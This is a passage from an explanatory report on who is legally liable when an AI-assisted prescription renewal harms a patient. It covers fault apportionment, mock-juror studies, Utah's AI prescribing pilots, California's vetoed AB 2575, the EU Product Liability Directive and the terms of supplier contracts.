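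The patient has two possible claims against the telehealth company. If the company employs the physician, it is liable for the physician's negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself, so a patient who wins against the physician may also win against the company. If the physician's employer is a separate medical group, the patient could still argue that the company presented the physician as its own.

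The other claim is that the company itself was negligent. If it allowed 30 seconds per case, or put the transcript three clicks away, she could argue that it made the mistake likely. The log of review times would be her best evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe an argument for treating the AI like an employee, so that the company using it is legally responsible for all of the AI's fault. A company that replaced a nurse with software would then face the same liability as before. This would be fair to patients, but so far it's mainly a proposal from legal scholars.

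The patient could bring a product liability claim against the software maker. Where strict liability applies, she has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. The usual justification, which a California judge gave in 1944, is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. No American state has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, so she would have to persuade the court that ordinary product law covers this software. She would probably also have to show that a better design was available, such as a fixed rule that checks every drug a patient names against a list of interactions.

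| Claim | What the patient must prove | Likely defense in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the physician | A careful physician would have found the interaction, and missing it caused the injury | The summary listed no new drugs |
| Employer's liability, against the telehealth company | The physician was negligent at work and the company employed her | A separate medical group employed her |
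| Negligence, against the telehealth company | Its staffing or screen design was careless and caused the injury | Other physicians catch such errors under the same conditions |
| Product liability, against the software maker | The software is a product, it was defective and the defect caused the injury | It only gave advice, and a physician made the decision |

### How fault becomes money

Suppose a jury finds the software maker 40% at fault, the physician 30%, the telehealth company 20% for rushing its reviewers, and the patient 10% for not telling the hospital about her lisinopril. In most states the patient's share would reduce her award from $200,000 to $180,000. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, which bars a claim by anyone even slightly at fault, she would get nothing.

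States also differ over who pays the $180,000. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the maker owes $80,000. If the company employs the physician, it owes $100,000, for its own 20% and her 30%. If the maker has gone bankrupt, the patient loses the $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $180,000 from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares from them.

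Many states use a threshold rule that falls between these two. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole award. A telehealth company's liability can therefore depend more on whether it employs its reviewers or contracts with them than on who the jury thinks was careless.

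### How the clinician's final decision shifts responsibility

If the AI had sent the renewal to the pharmacy by itself, the patient would mainly hold the telehealth company and the AI's maker responsible. Because a physician approved the renewal, both companies can blame the physician. The telehealth company can say that it hired a competent doctor, and the maker can say that it sold advice a professional was free to reject.

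According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. A physician who carelessly follows a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice claim, as she could for misreading a test.

American courts often let makers of prescription drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. A software maker would ask for the same treatment and point to its on-screen notice that summaries may be incomplete. But that defense concerns warnings, so it wouldn't necessarily excuse a bad design. The FDA's most demanding form of approval can also protect a device maker from many state claims. Software exempt from FDA review has never had that approval, so its maker can't use this defense.

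*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility. The designer is responsible for the AI's design and performance, the physician and the health care institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. In the invented case, all three are at fault because the software dropped a fact, the company set up a hurried review, and the physician approved a renewal without checking for new drugs.

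This division assumes that the physician could have checked the summary. If the company's screen had shown only the summary, with no transcript and no way to call the patient, it would be hard to say she read it carelessly. She might still be at fault for agreeing to approve prescriptions on those terms.

Physicians can't necessarily avoid liability by refusing to use AI either. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once a tool is accurate and widely used, a physician who misses something could be negligent for having ignored the tool.

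### The moral crumple zone

The reviewing physician risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for an action despite having little control over the system behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzes several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but according to a page by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, the moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

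A physician with 30 seconds per case fits this description well, because other people decided which questions the AI asks, what the summary shows and how long she can spend on it. If she had 15 minutes and the full record, it would be reasonable to hold her accountable for a careless approval.

It is less clear whether people actually blame the nearest human. In the experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants blamed machine drivers substantially, often as much as they blamed human drivers in similar roles. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people still held developers causally responsible when the AI acted with some independence. When the scenario included a developer, participants rated the human user as less causally responsible but rated the AI about the same. They judged a developer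 that skipped its safety evaluations about as harshly as one that ignored the results for profit.

These findings count against the idea that blame automatically falls on the operator. But the participants could blame the AI, which a real jury can't do. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors lose that option. They asked 199 American adults, recruited online, to act as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally bear fault, and divided it again among the other three.

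About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In one case, three of them first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they divided the fault again, one moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which lowered the company's share.

In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since the other parties' percentages have to rise when one party drops out. After the researchers allowed for that, the user or the victim still received extra blame in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

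Elish's idea therefore seems right about a minority of jurors but too strong as a general rule. The experiment also suggests that jurors could blame the patient, a risk the metaphor leaves out. A juror who can't hold the AI responsible for ignoring the word "spironolactone" may decide that the patient should have telephoned her doctor. However, the cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, which differ considerably from a physician's review of a prescription.

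Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims are harmed less when blame is misplaced. This would help injured patients collect compensation. It could also leave a careless reviewing physician owing the entire award, including the software maker's share, so the rule would need to be backed by good insurance.

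### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Legal scholars once worried that malpractice law would punish physicians for following unusual advice from AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 by recruiting about 2,000 American adults and analyzing the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

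Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with physicians at German academic hospitals. The table shows average ratings. A higher rating means participants found the decision more reasonable, so the physician would be less likely to lose.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
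|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave the worst ratings to a physician who rejected standard advice. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the ratings. The physician was safest when she agreed with an AI that recommended standard care. Among Americans, the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 1.90 points in the earlier study to 0.71 in the later one. The effect may be fading, but the two studies recruited people through different companies, which could also explain the change.

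Renewing a drug that a patient has taken for three years looks like ordinary care. Most jurors would probably find a physician reasonable for approving it on the AI's advice, unless the patient's lawyer persuades them that ordinary care includes asking about new drugs. If she refuses the renewal and the patient has a stroke after running out of tablets, she has rejected standard advice, which is the weakest position in the table.

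Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist hadn't.

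Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it cleared a scan. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know it doesn't.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged a brain scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she had read it once before seeing the result and again afterward, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

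This gives a service a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to have clinicians record a provisional decision before they see the AI's. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of deciding first from the benefit of reviewing the case twice. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI has missed the problem too, as it did in the invented renewal.

All these results give physicians a reason to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist who gives in to that pressure may order extra scans that burden the patient, and a physician reviewing renewals may approve one she doubts. The fear of a lawsuit adds to automation bias and makes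 her review a weaker safeguard.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony, including experts from both sides, and argue with one another before they decide. In the chemotherapy studies, participants also read that the physician's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove.

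The stories all end in injury, so the ratings measure how people judge a physician after harm has occurred, not how likely that harm was. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is confident the AI's advice will hurt the patient should reject it, whatever jurors might think.

None of the experiments on physicians had participants divide fault between the physician, her employer and the software maker, so they don't test Elish's idea directly. They also didn't involve renewals, or a reviewer working through a queue at 30 seconds per case. A useful experiment would keep the invented injury the same and vary how much time the company gave the physician. If jurors blamed her equally at 30 seconds and at 15 minutes, the moral crumple zone would be real for this kind of work.

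Court decisions would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. In June 2026, Stanford scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI shares the prescriber's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She also hadn't seen evidence that many such claims were coming. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

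The lack of court cases is only weak evidence that patients aren't being harmed. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to court can take years. Insurers see claims earlier than anyone else, but public figures on claims involving AI decision support are hard to find. A service that wants to know its risk can ask its insurer how the premium would change if physicians reviewed every patient's case, since the change reflects the insurer's estimate of that risk.

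### Utah's liability terms

Utah's pilots have the most explicit arrangements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every prescription goes out under the license and identification number of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. Before enrolling patients, a company must buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers harm originating from the AI, or self-insure. The company may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its user terms, and patients keep their usual legal claims.

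Nolla's agreement words the ban on disclaimers more strongly. The company's terms may not "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the company must send those terms to the state before launch. The agreement also makes the parent company and its subsidiary jointly responsible for the obligations, so the parent can't leave them to a subsidiary with no money.

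The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may have left a gap in the clause on patients' remedies. The clause preserves claims over physical harm "except as related to the relief granted" in the agreement. A company might argue that patients therefore can't sue over something the state allowed, such as letting an AI send a renewal without a physician's prior review. That argument would conflict with the ban on limiting liability, but the state could remove the doubt by stating that the exception applies only to enforcement by its licensing division.

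A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds. This may be adequate for a large hospital system, but it is risky for a start-up. Utah generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the fault, so if the company fails, the injured patient may not be able to collect the company's share from anyone else. The state should require a self-insured company to prove it has set money aside for claims or to buy outside insurance.

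Having a prescriber of record gives patients an accountable person and the pharmacist someone to call. This is fair while that physician reviews every renewal, but in the later phases she may have read only 5% to 10% of the renewals issued in her name. To win a case against her over a renewal she had not read, a patient would probably have to prove that she approved a bad protocol or supervised the AI carelessly. Even if the patient loses, the physician has to defend herself, so her position in the later phases is close to the one Elish described.

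### Mello's criticism of the Doctronic contract

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", partly because doctors handle emailed renewal requests without pay. But the state had agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract, and the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The company could therefore be protected from both the regulator and patients' claims.

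According to a Stanford Law School summary of the article, Mello also objects that there was little evidence before launch of how well the system worked, no plan for an independent evaluation and no plan to publish Doctronic's own results. Another objection is that automatic renewals could lead patients to miss the visits at which doctors check for other problems.

Nolla's contract resolves the concern about disclaimers for Nolla's patients, but it is less clear that anything has changed for Doctronic's. Although the Utah office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability, its list of changes to the Doctronic contract doesn't mention disclaimers. Doctronic users should check the current terms of service rather than assume that Nolla's clause applies to them.

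Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The policy helps patients only if it still pays when the company's terms of service disclaim all liability. American courts have often refused to enforce forms in which patients give up malpractice claims in advance, so the disclaimer might fail, but an injured patient shouldn't have to litigate that before being compensated.

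The state has partly met the objections about evidence by publishing the first five months' results and starting an independent review.

### California's attempt to protect clinicians

Assembly Member Liz Ortega's bill AB 2575 would have barred software makers and the organizations that use their products from making one argument. National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would prevent defendants from scapegoating the health worker who had used the AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsors.

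A superseding cause is a later event so important that it ends the responsibility of whoever made the first mistake. In the invented case, the maker would argue that the physician's failure to check the transcript was a superseding cause. The June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision support from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. California law already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

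The bill would not have made clinicians immune. Defendants could still have offered evidence about causation and others' share of the fault. The software maker could have argued to the jury that the physician was 30% or even 90% to blame, but not that her mistake eliminated its own liability.

LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the bill got 18 votes to 10 in the state Senate on August 28, short of the 21 it needed, and that the Senate agreed to reconsider it the same day. It later reached the governor, who vetoed it on September 30, the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that the vetoed version still contained the liability clause.

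The governor's stated reasons concerned a different part of the bill, which protected workers from retaliation "based solely on" their decision to follow or override the AI. He thought that test was impractical and doubted that the state's labor commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such disputes. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* had objected that hospitals couldn't act against a worker even when a patient was harmed. None of these is an argument against the liability clause, and the governor asked the Legislature to return to the subject, so the clause could reappear in a separate bill.

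For now, a defendant in California can still argue that the clinician's failure was a superseding cause, but that argument will often be hard to win. A later mistake usually doesn't end the first party's responsibility if that party should have foreseen it. Clinicians have repeatedly accepted wrong advice from AI in experiments, so an AI's maker would struggle to argue that a missed error was unforeseeable.

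### The European Union's new directive

The EU has made software makers much easier to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a patient has to prove that a defect in the software caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless. Software released earlier remains under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether standalone software counted as a product.

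A patient without access to an AI system's records could find it almost impossible to prove a defect. The directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A summary that omitted a drug the patient had typed in plain words might well qualify as an obvious malfunction.

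The directive also deals with the problem AB 2575 tried to solve. A maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the injury. The European patient could recover her full loss from the software maker even if the physician should have caught the mistake. The maker could then seek a contribution from the physician under national law. The patient's compensation can still be reduced if she was partly at fault.

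A telehealth company can count as a manufacturer under these rules without selling software, because the term includes businesses that put their own name on a product or develop one for their own use. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. No contract term can exclude or limit the patient's rights under the directive.

Makers keep some defenses. In most countries they can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense is unlikely to succeed for a missing drug interaction, which a simple test would have found. Makers can also remain liable for defects caused by later updates or by their failure to supply a safety update.

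The directive covers products, so a patient's claim against a physician still depends on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Each member state has to write the product directive into its own law, so a service should check the national version where its patients live.

### What the contract with the supplier has to settle

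A contract between a health service and its software supplier can't take away an injured patient's claims, because the patient hasn't signed it. The contract decides which of the two ultimately pays. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies can settle this before any harm happens or negotiate it after a claim, and settling it beforehand is much easier.

The most important term is the indemnity, a promise by one side to repay the other for certain losses. A fair indemnity would make each side pay for errors in what it controls. The supplier would pay when its software omitted or distorted something the patient had said, and the service would pay when its physician ignored a fact shown on the screen. The hypothetical injury doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the AI left the drug out of the summary but the transcript still included it. The contract should specify how the two sides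 will divide such a loss, or name someone to decide.

A cap on the supplier's liability can remove much of the indemnity's value. Suppose the telehealth company has paid the patient $180,000 and the supplier's share is $80,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, and those are $30,000, the company bears the other $50,000. The cap should be at least as high as the supplier's insurance coverage, and it should not apply to losses from a defect the supplier concealed.

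| Point to settle | A term that would suit the invented case |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Both companies and the reviewing physician have policies that name AI-assisted prescribing, and claims made after the contract ends are still covered |
| The physician's protection | The service pays for her defense and any award unless she acted recklessly, and nobody settles by blaming her without her agreement |
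| Permitted cases | The supplier states which patients, drugs and decisions the software is for, and the service is responsible if it goes beyond them |
| Conditions of review | The physician sees the patient's own words, can contact her and has a guaranteed minimum time per case |
| Error rates | The supplier discloses how often the software wrongly recommends renewal, for each group of drugs, and updates the figures |
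| Software changes | The supplier gives notice of each update, and the service can test it or keep the old version |
| Incidents | Each side tells the other about a serious error within 24 hours, and either can stop the software |
| Terms for patients | Neither company disclaims liability for injury |
| Records | The parties keep the transcript, summary, software version and review log for as long as a patient could sue |

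The physician should know these terms before she agrees to sign prescriptions. An early version of AB 2575 would have let clinicians ask for a summary of the software's intended use, known risks and validation. California didn't enact that right, but a medical group can write it into the contract. The summary would help a physician decide whether she can do the work responsibly.

Many suppliers prefer to keep their AI's error rates private. The radiology experiments suggest that jurors treat a clinician more leniently when they know how often the AI fails. If the contract makes those rates confidential, the clinician may be unable to use them in her defense. The service should insist on an exception for legal claims and for reports to regulators.

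The supplier's duty to cooperate also has to continue after the contract ends. A patient may sue several years after the injury, when the software has changed many times and the supplier may have a new owner. Someone will then need to show what the AI asked the patient, what she answered and what the physician saw on the screen.
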